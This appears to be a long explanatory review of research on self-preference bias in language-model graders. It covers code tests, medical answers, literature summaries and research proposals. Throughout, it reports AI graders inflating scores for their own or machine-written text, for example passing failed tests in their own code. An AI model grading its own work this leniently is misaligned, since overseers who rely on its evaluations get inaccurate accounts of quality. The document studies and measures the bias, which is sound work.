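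Suppose that Acc is 0.6, LSP is 0.9 and ILSP is 0.4. In 100 pairs, the grader's own text is better in 60, and the grader chooses it in 54 of those and rejects it in six. Its own text is worse in the other 40, but the grader still chooses it in 16. The bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. This matches the counts, because the grader chose its own text in 70 pairs when it was better in only 60, an excess of 10 in 100.

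A total like this can mislead, because a grader that guesses can look biased. If it picks at random in every pair, LSP and ILSP are both 0.5. If its own text is better in only 20 of the 100 pairs, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30, which looks like a large bias even though the grader has no preference. If its text is better in 80 pairs, the result is −0.30. The two kinds of error can also cancel out and hide a real problem. The researchers therefore concentrated on ILSP and looked for a control that would show how much of it comes from guessing.

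### Swapping in another model's bad answer

For each question on which the grader's own answer lost to a rival's, the researchers looked for another model's answer that had lost to the same rival. They then showed the grader this substitute beside the rival's answer. Neither answer in this pair is the grader's own, so self-preference cannot explain any preference for the worse one.

In the example, the grader chose its own bad answers 40% of the time. If it chooses the substitutes 35% of the time, the self-specific excess is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. Over the 40 pairs, that is two of its 16 undeserved choices. It would have made the other 14 even if the bad answer had come from another model.

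The researchers applied the control to reruns of four earlier experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues and *Beyond the Surface*, with a total of 37,448 comparisons. They report that uncertainty explains 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and that half of the results lose statistical significance. The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, in which a result that turns negative counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping those reductions at 100% would lower the average to about 85%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

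Some results differ greatly from the average. The table shows the percentage of times a grader chose a bad answer, and the difference in percentage points.

| Grader and task | Its own bad answer | Another model's bad answer | Self-specific excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, facts | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
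| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |

Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference, though the maths result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 wrong answers. Its 54.1% cannot be compared directly with the 86% above, because the rerun averaged the model's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts.

The researchers attribute a grader's choice of another model's bad answer to uncertainty. They have some evidence for this, since graders' probabilities were about as close to 50–50 for their own bad answers as for the substitutes. But a preference for confident prose would also make graders choose both kinds of bad answer more often. So would a preference for machine-written text when the rival answer is by a person, because the grader's own answer and the substitute are both machine-written. The control subtracts all of these effects and leaves only what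 is specific to the grader's own text.

The comparison is only fair if the substitute is about as bad as the answer it replaces. On maths, facts and code, the researchers first used only substitutes with the same wrong final answer, then only those from the models closest to the grader in ability. Both versions gave broadly similar results, with more random variation. In a separate check across the tasks, leaving out substitutes written by models from the grader's own developer also made little difference, so a preference for those models was not hiding a larger effect.

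### The news-summary experiment again

One of the four reruns repeated the experiment in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own news summaries. This time GPT-5 decided which of two summaries was better, using a prompt that the researchers had tuned against a small set of human judgments. They then compared how often each grader chose the summary GPT-5 had judged worse when that summary was the grader's own and when it was another model's.

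| Grader and dataset | Its own losing summary | Another model's losing summary | Self-specific excess | Losing summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 46.8 | 69.0 | −22.2 | 114 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 50.0 | 69.8 | −19.8 | 173 |

All four results turned negative. Each grader chose its own summary about half the time when that summary was the worse one, but chose other models' worse summaries more than two-thirds of the time. On this evidence, neither model favored its own summaries.

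The negative numbers don't show that the graders undervalued their own summaries, though. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. Two summaries can lose to the same rival and still differ in quality. If the rival's summary deserves a 4, GPT-4's may deserve a 2 and the substitute a 3, and an accurate grader would then be less likely to reject the substitute.

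GPT-5's verdicts are also questionable here, because it comes from the same developer as both graders and GPT-4 disagreed with it about most of the substitutes. Without human verdicts on these pairs, we can't tell which model was right. The rerun doesn't show whether GPT-4 favours machine-written text in general, since people wrote some of the rival summaries and the control removes any such preference. However, it does weaken the original experiment's narrower claim that GPT-4 favours its own summaries because they are its own.

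### Wrongly passed criteria in rubric grading

A rubric with yes-or-no questions might seem to leave less room for self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this with twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of which wrote texts and graded everyone's. It looks only at criteria that a text fails and asks how often the grader passes them anyway:

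ratio = (share of failed criteria that the grader passes in its own text) / (the same share, averaged over unrelated models' texts)

If a grader passes 30% of the criteria that its own text fails and 20% of the criteria that unrelated models' text fails, the ratio is 30/20 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the grader is. Models from the grader's own family don't count as unrelated, because a preference for their text would raise the denominator and lower the ratio.

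For an objective check, the researchers turned 5,685 software tests for 177 programming problems into grading criteria. The grader read the code and judged whether it would pass each test, and running the code showed whether each judgement was correct.

| Grader | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio | Accuracy on all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
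| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader in the study and also had the highest ratio. Its own code failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of those failures (38%). This barely affected its overall accuracy, because the 337 verdicts were about half a percent of the nearly 70,000 it gave. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 hardly ever passed other models' failures. It would therefore be an excellent grader for comparing other companies' models, but it would miss more than a third of the faults in its own code.

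A low ratio does not by itself make a model a good grader. Gemma 3 27B graded its own code almost exactly as it graded other models' code, but it marked about half of the failed tests as passed, whichever model wrote the code. Qwen 3 235B rarely marked a failed test as passed, but it was right only 65% of the time, so most of its errors were rejections of code that worked.

Mistakes in a strong model's code may simply be harder to spot. The researchers checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one similarly able model at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. The ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison uses between 209 and 247 tests, so these ratios are imprecise, but even the low end of each range is above 3. Harder-to-spot mistakes probably explain a good part of the ratio of 20, but not all of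 it.

The effect was much weaker on simple instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two graders were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but this is based on seven wrongly passed criteria out of 32. The researchers also used these instructions to compare grading formats on the open-weight models. Pairwise comparison produced the most self-preference, and rubric grading produced about as much as direct scoring. One explanation is that pairwise comparison puts the grader's own text beside another model's, which makes its own text easier to recognize.

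### Scores on medical conversations

The study's other test, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are matters of judgment that no program can check, so the study used the majority vote of five models as the reference. Several graders were stricter with their own responses than with those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick passed 17% of the criteria that its own responses failed according to that vote, and 24% of those that unrelated models' responses failed, a ratio of 0.71. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 0.90, while GPT-5 was more lenient with its own responses, with a ratio of 1.54.

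To measure the effect on a model's final score, the researchers compared each grader's scores with the reference and subtracted the grader's average leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many. Errors of this size could reorder the top models in a ranking.

Self-preference accounts for only part of the 10.9 points by which Gemma overrated its own responses, since six other graders, two of them from its own family, also overrated them by three to five points. The contrast between a model's own grades and those of other graders is sharper for GPT-5, because nine of the other eleven graders underrated its responses. In both cases, the reference is a weak point because it includes a vote from each developer's models, which hides some of the bias. When the researchers left the grader's own family out of the reference, GPT-5's ratio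 rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Graders were also slightly more lenient with their own work when a criterion described a fault, such as wordiness, than when it described a merit. For summaries, "Does it exaggerate the result?" would be a criterion that describes a fault. Having a panel of graders vote reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. On the code tests, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 when five models voted on its work.

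### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from how they express the result. One attributes about nine-tenths of self-preference to uncertainty, while the other finds that it persists even with objective criteria. In the worked example, 40% against 35% is an excess of only five points, so uncertainty explains 87.5% of the undeserved choices. Expressed as a ratio, the same result is 40/35 = 1.14. An average of 89.6% explained corresponds to a ratio of roughly 1.1, and most of the ratios for instructions and medical conversations are between 0.7 and 1.3.

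Both studies also find large exceptions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers to factual questions 65.4% of the time and substitutes 42.1% of the time, a ratio of about 1.6. This is well below GPT-5's ratio on code, even after the adjustment for difficulty, but the study's graders were mostly open models from 2024 and did not include GPT-5. The study also matched every bad answer with another bad answer to the same question, a stricter control than an average over unrelated models.

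The studies are therefore compatible. For most graders, undeserved preference for their own text is mostly ordinary error, but a few have a large extra preference on particular tasks, so an average over many graders is little help to someone using only one.

### Whether more capable models are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to take quality out of the question by comparing only texts of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own in both orders. From this they subtracted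 how often it chose a given answer in both orders when both were by other models:

bias = (rate of choosing its own answer) − (rate of choosing a given answer by another model)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of equal pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero.

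A model's bias showed no clear relationship with the quality of its own answers. Yang and colleagues also tested grading ability on pairs of answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart, and 13 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of those 13 clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three did neither. A model can therefore tell good answers from bad ones and still be unfair when the answers are close in quality. This is consistent with the finding that strong models' self-preference is mostly justified, because that preference came from differences in quality, which Yang and colleagues' design removes.

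The measure has weaknesses. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap within which two answers count as equal, so many pairs labelled equal may differ in quality. Three experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had chosen hard cases.

The baseline also doesn't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. By their definition, each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline both ways round, so a preference for the longer answer adds to the count one way and not the other. The result is half the share of pairs in which the grader kept its choice when the order changed. A model that prefers long answers and writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself.

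Letting a grader reason before its verdict seems to reduce errors in general more reliably than it reduces the difference between how it grades its own text and others'. Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, but with the substitute control, the benefit was inconsistent. Qwen2.5-14B's self-specific excess on maths rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points with reasoning, while Llama 3.1 8B's excess on facts fell from 0.3 to −12.2. In the rubric study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on simple instructions rose from 84% to 92% when the researchers set a level of reasoning, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

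### Medical answers from newer models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* covers more recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes only the grader:

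rank bias = (average position from the other graders) − (position from the model that wrote the answer)

Position 1 is best, so a positive number means the model placed its own answer higher than the other graders did. The average bias was 1.22 positions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94. The other graders put its answers at about position 4.7 on average, near the middle of the list, and it put them at about 1.7. The average bias was about the same, 1.26, when the researchers removed the grading criteria. It was roughly half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62, when the models graded simulated consultations with patients.

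Counting only how often a model ranked its own answer above a competitor's would have given a different result. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other graders also put it near the top, at about position 2.0, so it could have gained only about one position. It gained 0.97. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of its competitors and would look unbiased by that count, yet it placed its answers 0.73 positions higher than the other graders did.

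Raw scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but it graded other models' answers even more harshly and ranked its own above 93.7% of them.

Part of the bias in the weakest models may be random error. A grader that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at position 4.5 on average. If the other graders put that answer at 7, the grader would show a bias of 2.5 positions without any self-preference. This could explain the small bias of Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers ranked last. It can't explain the results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, because the other graders ranked those two models' answers in the upper half, and random ranking would have lowered their rank.

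The verdict on quality here is independent of the individual grader, but it still comes from language models. If GPT-5.6 Sol's answers contain something clinically valuable that the other seven models overlook, Sol's high ranking would be correct. Physicians have not finished their blind review of the answers, so the study can't yet rule this out.

### From code and medicine to scientific summaries

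Chen and colleagues expect their findings to extend to more subjective tasks. They argue that the causes of self-preference lie in the model and its training, and that most real texts contain claims that someone can check. That is a reasonable argument for expecting some effect, but the size varies too much between tasks for a good result on code to replace a test on summaries. GPT-5's ratio was 20 on code and about 1.5 on both instructions and medical conversations. Llama 4 Maverick was too easy on itself on code and too strict on medical conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own code but not its own answers to everyday requests.

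The medical studies are closer in subject, but their graders judged replies to questions and conversations, not summaries of a document. A grader that has the trial report should be less uncertain about plain facts such as the number of participants. But when it judges whether "cures" is too strong a word, it may still be as uncertain as a model that couldn't solve the maths problem.

The methods used in these experiments apply to scientific summaries better than the numerical results do. Before grading begins, researchers can record what a trial found, such as 60 participants and fewer symptoms, and use those facts as criteria with known answers, as the rubric study did with software tests. They can then count how often a grader accepts the overstated claim that the drug "cures the disease" in its own summaries and in other models' summaries. If the rates are 30% for its own and 28% for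 the others, the grader has trouble judging the evidence, and giving it only other models' summaries would hardly help. If the rates are 30% and 5%, doing so would prevent most of those mistakes.

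## Literature summaries: model graders against researchers' judgments

No program can check whether a literature summary is good, so most studies of graders in this area use researchers' opinions as the reference.

### How SciArena turns votes into a ranking

On the voting platform SciArena, a researcher first asks a question, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterise for use in medicine. A language model turns the question into search queries and retrieves up to 40 passages from 11.7 million full papers and up to 20 abstracts from more than 100 million. A ranking program keeps the best 30 extracts. Two models, picked at random, each receive the question and these extracts and write an answer with citations. Another model puts both answers into the same plain format so that bold type or bullet points don't sway the vote. The researcher reads the answers side by side, without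 knowing which models wrote them, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both bad". Because both models work from the same extracts, the vote compares how well they use the literature, not how well they search it.

The platform has collected 20,832 votes, of which 11% were ties or "both bad". The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, who took an hour's training. To turn the votes into a ranking, Zhao and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a strength β and predicts that

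P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each model. Two models that were never paired directly can still be compared through other models that both were paired with.

The leaderboard shows the models' strengths as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In January 2026, OpenAI's o3 was first with 1151 points and Llama 4 Scout was last with 830. On this scale, o3 should win about 86% of comparisons between the two. Claude Opus 4.1 was second, 25 points behind o3, which gives o3 about a 54% chance of winning a comparison between them. With enough votes, a ranking can separate two models even though either could easily write the better answer to a particular question.

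Zhao and colleagues checked the votes in several ways. A second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time on average, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When voters saw the same pair again after at least two weeks, they repeated their verdict 94% of the time, so experts differ from each other more than they change their own minds. Three of the authors also reviewed a sample of votes from the wider research community. Of the 133 they could judge, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 defensible and 12 wrong. This test is easier to pass than a second independent vote, because the reviewers only had to decide whether someone else's choice was acceptable.

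### How often graders match the votes

SciArena-Eval tests graders on 2,000 of these votes, 500 from each of four research areas. It leaves out ties, and answer A wins half of the pairs. The grader sees the question and both answers and picks one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The best grader, o3, matched the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, followed by o4-mini at 64.8% and GPT-5 at 63.2%. The two Llama 4 models scored below 58%. With 2,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the top three are effectively tied. The newest of the 13 models tested is GPT-5, from August 2025, and Ai2 (2025), the research institute that helped to build SciArena, had already reported the 65.1% figure that July. These results therefore cover graders more than a year old, not the strongest models of late 2026.

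A second expert agreed with the first only 82% of the time, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target for the graders. If that figure also holds for the pairs in SciArena-Eval, o3's accuracy was about halfway between chance and a second expert's. The graders also had less information because, unlike the voters, they could not open the cited papers.

A newer model did better in a small test. In *The Alien Space of Science*, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs of texts. But the texts were reports of machine-run research, and judging those is a different task from judging summaries of published papers.

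### Single summaries and whole systems

A grader that is right on 65% of individual pairs of summaries may still rank systems correctly. Suppose systems X and Y each summarise the literature on the same 100 questions, and researchers prefer X's summary for 70 and Y's for 30. Two graders judge the same pairs.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks X where researchers prefer X (70 questions) | 50 | 40 |
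| Picks Y where researchers prefer Y (30 questions) | 15 | 25 |
| Total agreement with researchers | 65 | 65 |
| Total picks for X | 65 | 45 |

Both graders agree with the researchers on 65 questions. Grader 1 makes 20 mistakes against X and 15 against Y. These nearly cancel out, so it correctly ranks X first. Grader 2 makes 30 mistakes against X and only 5 against Y, so it wrongly ranks Y first, and more questions would not correct this. Neither grader is much use for telling whether one particular summary is better than another.

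In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement. Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored long reports on computer science questions by averaging four measures: how much of the expected content a report covers, how many of its paragraphs are relevant, and two measures of whether its citations support its claims. Five experts ranked the reports three at a time, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. Their rankings covered 200 questions and six systems, which gave 600 pairs of reports.

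On single pairs, the grader matched the experts 51.6% of the time, and the experts matched each other 55.0% of the time. These figures are lower than SciArena's partly because a tie counts as a separate verdict, so one expert's "tie" and another's "A" count as a disagreement. Another reason is that several of the systems were about equally good. When the researchers kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system, agreement rose substantially, so the agreement percentage depends partly on which systems a study compares.

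To compare rankings, Hwang and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which, leaving ties aside, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

The correlation between the grader and the experts was 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for whole systems, which means that they put about 70% of pairs of systems in the same order. With only six systems, one of them can change the result a lot. Without the reports from Elicit, a commercial research tool, the correlation rose to 0.70. The experts ranked Elicit lower than the grader did, possibly because the researchers had converted every report to a common format that didn't suit Elicit's. Five runs with newer or larger graders, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave similar results, with 51.5% to 57.1% agreement on single pairs.

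Experts' votes for the better report are also a weak test of whether a grader judges a particular quality well. The grader's scores for covering the expected content agreed with experts' overall preferences in only 25% of pairs, but with the same experts' ratings of coverage in 58%. In a separate check of citations, the grader and the experts judged the same claims and agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim. When they disagreed, the grader was usually more lenient.

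Hwang and colleagues also conclude that the grader agrees more with researchers who have general knowledge of a topic than with specialists. It matched the generalists' overall preferences in 65.0% of 60 pairs and the specialists' in 57.3% of 75 pairs. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The specialists also judged different questions, which they had written themselves.

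### LitReview Arena

Neither SciArena nor Ai2's test included summaries written by people. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SciArena's, did include them, and its grader's ranking went badly wrong as a result. The team took topics from well-cited surveys of artificial intelligence and asked 105 people who had written papers in the field to compare anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. They made about 3,000 judgments, giving a separate verdict on each of five criteria each time. Human drafts ranked first on all five. On overall usefulness, the machine systems won 208 of 904 decided matches against human drafts (23%).

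The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The table shows how often the model agreed with the experts, how often two experts agreed with each other, and the rank correlation between its ratings of the systems and the experts' ratings.

| Criterion | Grader and expert | Two experts | Ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 83.3% | 0.552 |
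| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 0.442 |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 0.467 |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 0.430 |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 0.467 |

The paper concludes that the grader does moderately well on coverage and fails on criteria that require synthesis, such as research suggestions. The rankings support this, but the results for single comparisons suggest otherwise. On research suggestions, the grader agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. It fell furthest short of the experts' agreement with each other on coverage and overall usefulness, where they mostly agreed. The comparison is rough, because the grader automatically got half a point whenever an expert voted for a tie or "both bad", which pulls its score towards 50%. The figures for two experts may also come from very few pairs, since they are all multiples of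 1/36.

The full rankings show where the correlation of 0.467 comes from. Experts put the human drafts first of ten on overall usefulness, and the grader put them eighth. Among the nine machine systems, the two rankings were almost the same, with just two pairs of neighbours swapped. The published ratings give a rank correlation of 0.97 for the machine systems alone and 0.64 with the human drafts included. (The paper's own figure is lower still, perhaps because it comes from a different set of comparisons.)

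The same grader therefore behaved like Grader 1 when it compared machines with each other and like Grader 2 when it compared them with people. Someone could have relied on its ranking to choose between two literature-review systems, but would have got the wrong answer about whether machines had caught up with human reviewers. The pattern fits a preference for machine-written text. Both swaps among the machine systems moved a Qwen system up one place, which would also fit a same-family preference, but the experts had rated the swapped systems so closely that chance could explain the changes.

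Adding a second model grader would not have exposed the problem, because Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on overall usefulness 74.7% of the time, more often than Qwen3 agreed with the experts.

Stronger graders did better. The rank correlation for overall usefulness was 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although GPT-5.4 scored only 0.370 on support for claims. LitReview Arena also tested adding examples to the prompt. These were up to three past comparisons with a similar structure and three on a similar topic, all with the experts' verdicts, and three research gaps taken from human drafts. They raised Qwen3's correlation from 0.467 to 0.792 and Claude's to 0.976. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised Qwen3's to 0.634. Because the correlation depends so much on where the human drafts are ranked, some of the gain may come from teaching the grader to recognise and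 favour human drafts, which is less useful than teaching it to judge a review.

### A panel of graders and lay readers

Goldsack, Scarton and Lin (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond*, found that a panel of graders tracked people's overall preferences even though its members rarely agreed with one another. They had five models summarise biomedical papers for the general public in two ways. In the plain method, they asked the model only for a summary suitable for non-experts. In the two-stage method, the model first answered questions that the journal eLife asks its authors, such as who might benefit from the findings, and then used its answers to write the summary.

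Four people with no background in biomedicine and three small graders (Command R, Claude Haiku and GPT-3.5) chose the more useful summary for 20 papers per model. A majority vote decided each group's choice.

| Model that wrote the summaries | Readers choosing two-stage | Graders choosing two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 40% |
| Mixtral | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65% | 80% |
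| DBRX | 70% | 85% |

The two panels preferred the same method for every model, and their support for the two-stage method followed the same order across models. Goldsack and colleagues conclude that a panel of graders is an effective stand-in for human readers.

On single pairs of summaries, though, two readers agreed 55% of the time and two graders 47%, less than the 50% expected by chance. When three graders each choose between two summaries, average agreement of 47% means that all three agreed on only about 20 of the 100 pairs. The paper doesn't compare the two panels' verdicts pair by pair, so its evidence supports using the graders to choose between methods but not between individual summaries. Even the choice of method rests on only 20 papers per model, where a result of 55% means 11 votes to nine.

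The graders judged which summary would be more useful to a lay audience, but their prompt did not include the paper, so they could not check either summary's claims.

### What researchers and graders reward

A grader may disagree with researchers because its judgments depend on different features of a summary. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tested this on 12,249 SciArena votes and 169 votes from ResearchQA, a smaller collection of answers to scientific questions. They had four open models judge the same pairs of answers in both orders, then estimated how each feature was related to an answer's chance of winning, holding the other features constant.

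For each feature, the table shows how much an answer's chance of winning on SciArena changes, in percentage points, when its lead over the other answer on that feature grows by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between pairs.

| Feature | Researchers | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Citations spread over more sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −12.8 (Skywork), −2.1 (Llama), no clear effect (Gemma, Qwen) |
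| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | Much stronger than for researchers |
| Greater length | No clear effect | Strong preference (Gemma, Qwen), negligible (Skywork) |

Researchers and graders both preferred answers that cited a wider range of sources, but the graders gave this about three to four times as much weight. The researchers' dislike of extra citations seems to conflict with SciArena's own analysis, which found that answers with more citations did very slightly better. This may be because answers with more citations usually also cite more sources. Once the spread of sources is held constant, extra citations are mostly repeats.

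SciArena also found that voters favored answers more when more of their citations supported the text, and less when more were irrelevant or contradicted it. Graders that can't open the sources have to rely on how the references look. On ResearchQA, researchers scored answers about 10 points lower per standard deviation of mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list, but the graders showed no comparable penalty.

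Hou and colleagues then deliberately damaged the reference lists. Scrambling the words in titles or changing the years reduced all four graders' likelihood of choosing an answer by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the links to the wrong titles, which a reader would discover by clicking on one, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. The graders also penalised wrong past years more than future years, although a future year is obviously wrong. They notice that something about a reference list is odd, but this isn't the same as checking whether the cited papers support the answer.

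Length made no clear difference to researchers' choices on SciArena, but on ResearchQA a longer answer was 21 points more likely to win. All the ResearchQA pairs compare the same two models, so this may partly reflect a preference for the model that wrote longer answers. Either way, a grader tuned to match one group of researchers could favor longer answers when another group doesn't.

### When two kinds of human judgment disagree

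The choice of human reference can also change the result when the same people supply both judgments. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked ten specialists to each write a summary of 200 to 300 words on a clinical question. Three models, Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, summarised the literature on the same questions from abstracts they retrieved from PubMed, the database of medical papers. Each specialist then judged the four unsigned summaries for each of five questions they had not written about. The study used no model graders.

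For correctness, completeness and conciseness, the specialists started at 10 and took off a point for each flaw. They also rated usefulness from 1 to 10.

| | Specialist's summary | Sonnet's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for usefulness came close (p = 0.057). Fifty evaluations may have been too few to detect a real difference. When the specialists had to pick a favourite, they chose the human summary in 26 of 50 cases, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance.

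Their comments help explain the gap. They valued summaries that gave doses, cited the major trials and guidelines, followed the order in which a clinician thinks about treatment, and interpreted the evidence instead of listing it. A rubric that only deducts points for flaws cannot reward any of this. A summary with no errors and no insight gets a 10, and most scores were already so close to 10 that a better summary could hardly stand out.

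The specialists identified the human summary in 32 of 50 cases, when guessing would have given 12 or 13, so some may have favoured it because they thought a colleague had written it. Many of their comments were also answers to a question about why a summary seemed human, which encourages people to look for differences. But one specialist who recognised the human summary still thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

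A grader that gave the specialists' and Sonnet's summaries equal marks would look accurate when checked against the rubric scores, but would seem to undervalue human writing when checked against the specialists' preferences. A study that reports only one of these comparisons could therefore make the same grader look fair or biased. The headache study doesn't settle which reference is right. The rubric scores are better evidence of whether a summary contains errors, while the preferences are better evidence of whether a clinician would want to use it.

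## Research proposals graded blind by people and by models

It is hard to show that a grader has given any one research proposal the wrong score. A reader can check a summary against the papers it covers, but has to predict whether a proposed plan would succeed, and experts often disagree. Researchers can, however, give people and models the same unsigned proposals and scoring form, then check whether human and model scores differ more on machine-written proposals than on human-written ones.

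### Eight projects in physics and astronomy

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues ran such a test on eight projects in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), a study led from Kavli IPMU at the University of Tokyo. The topics ranged from the surroundings of merging black holes to the debris lasers leave when they cut ceramics. For each project, an expert supplied a title, a paragraph of background and a goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan with at most five steps and a time estimate for each. A student from outside the field gave the expert's text to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, in versions available between June and September 2025, and kept each model's first answer.

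The four proposals for each project therefore shared an idea but differed in their plans for pursuing it. People wrote eight of the 32 proposals and models wrote the other 24. The instructions to both listed the grading criteria.

Four faculty members or senior postdocs read all 32 proposals with the names removed. They guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, then scored it from 1 to 5 on clarity and structure, choice of methods, planning of resources and tools, and feasibility. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 did the same task with the same instructions. The table shows the average of the four scores.

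| Author of the proposal | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Average of the three models | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 |
| Human expert | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers gave both kinds of proposal about 3.5. The two model graders nearly matched them on the human-written proposals but scored the machine-written ones almost a point higher. Leniency would have raised the scores of both kinds. Over all 32 proposals, Claude's mean score was 0.74 points above the human reviewers', and someone who looked only at that difference could easily mistake it for leniency.

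### Machine text in general or the grader's own family

The size of the bias is the grader's gap between machine and human proposals, less the human reviewers' gap. For Claude this is

(4.47 − 3.59) − (3.51 − 3.52) = 0.88 + 0.01 = 0.89,

and for ChatGPT it is 0.95. Subtracting the reviewers' gap removes any difference in quality that people could see. It hardly matters here because they saw almost none, but if they had preferred the machine proposals by half a point, Claude's bias would be only 0.38.

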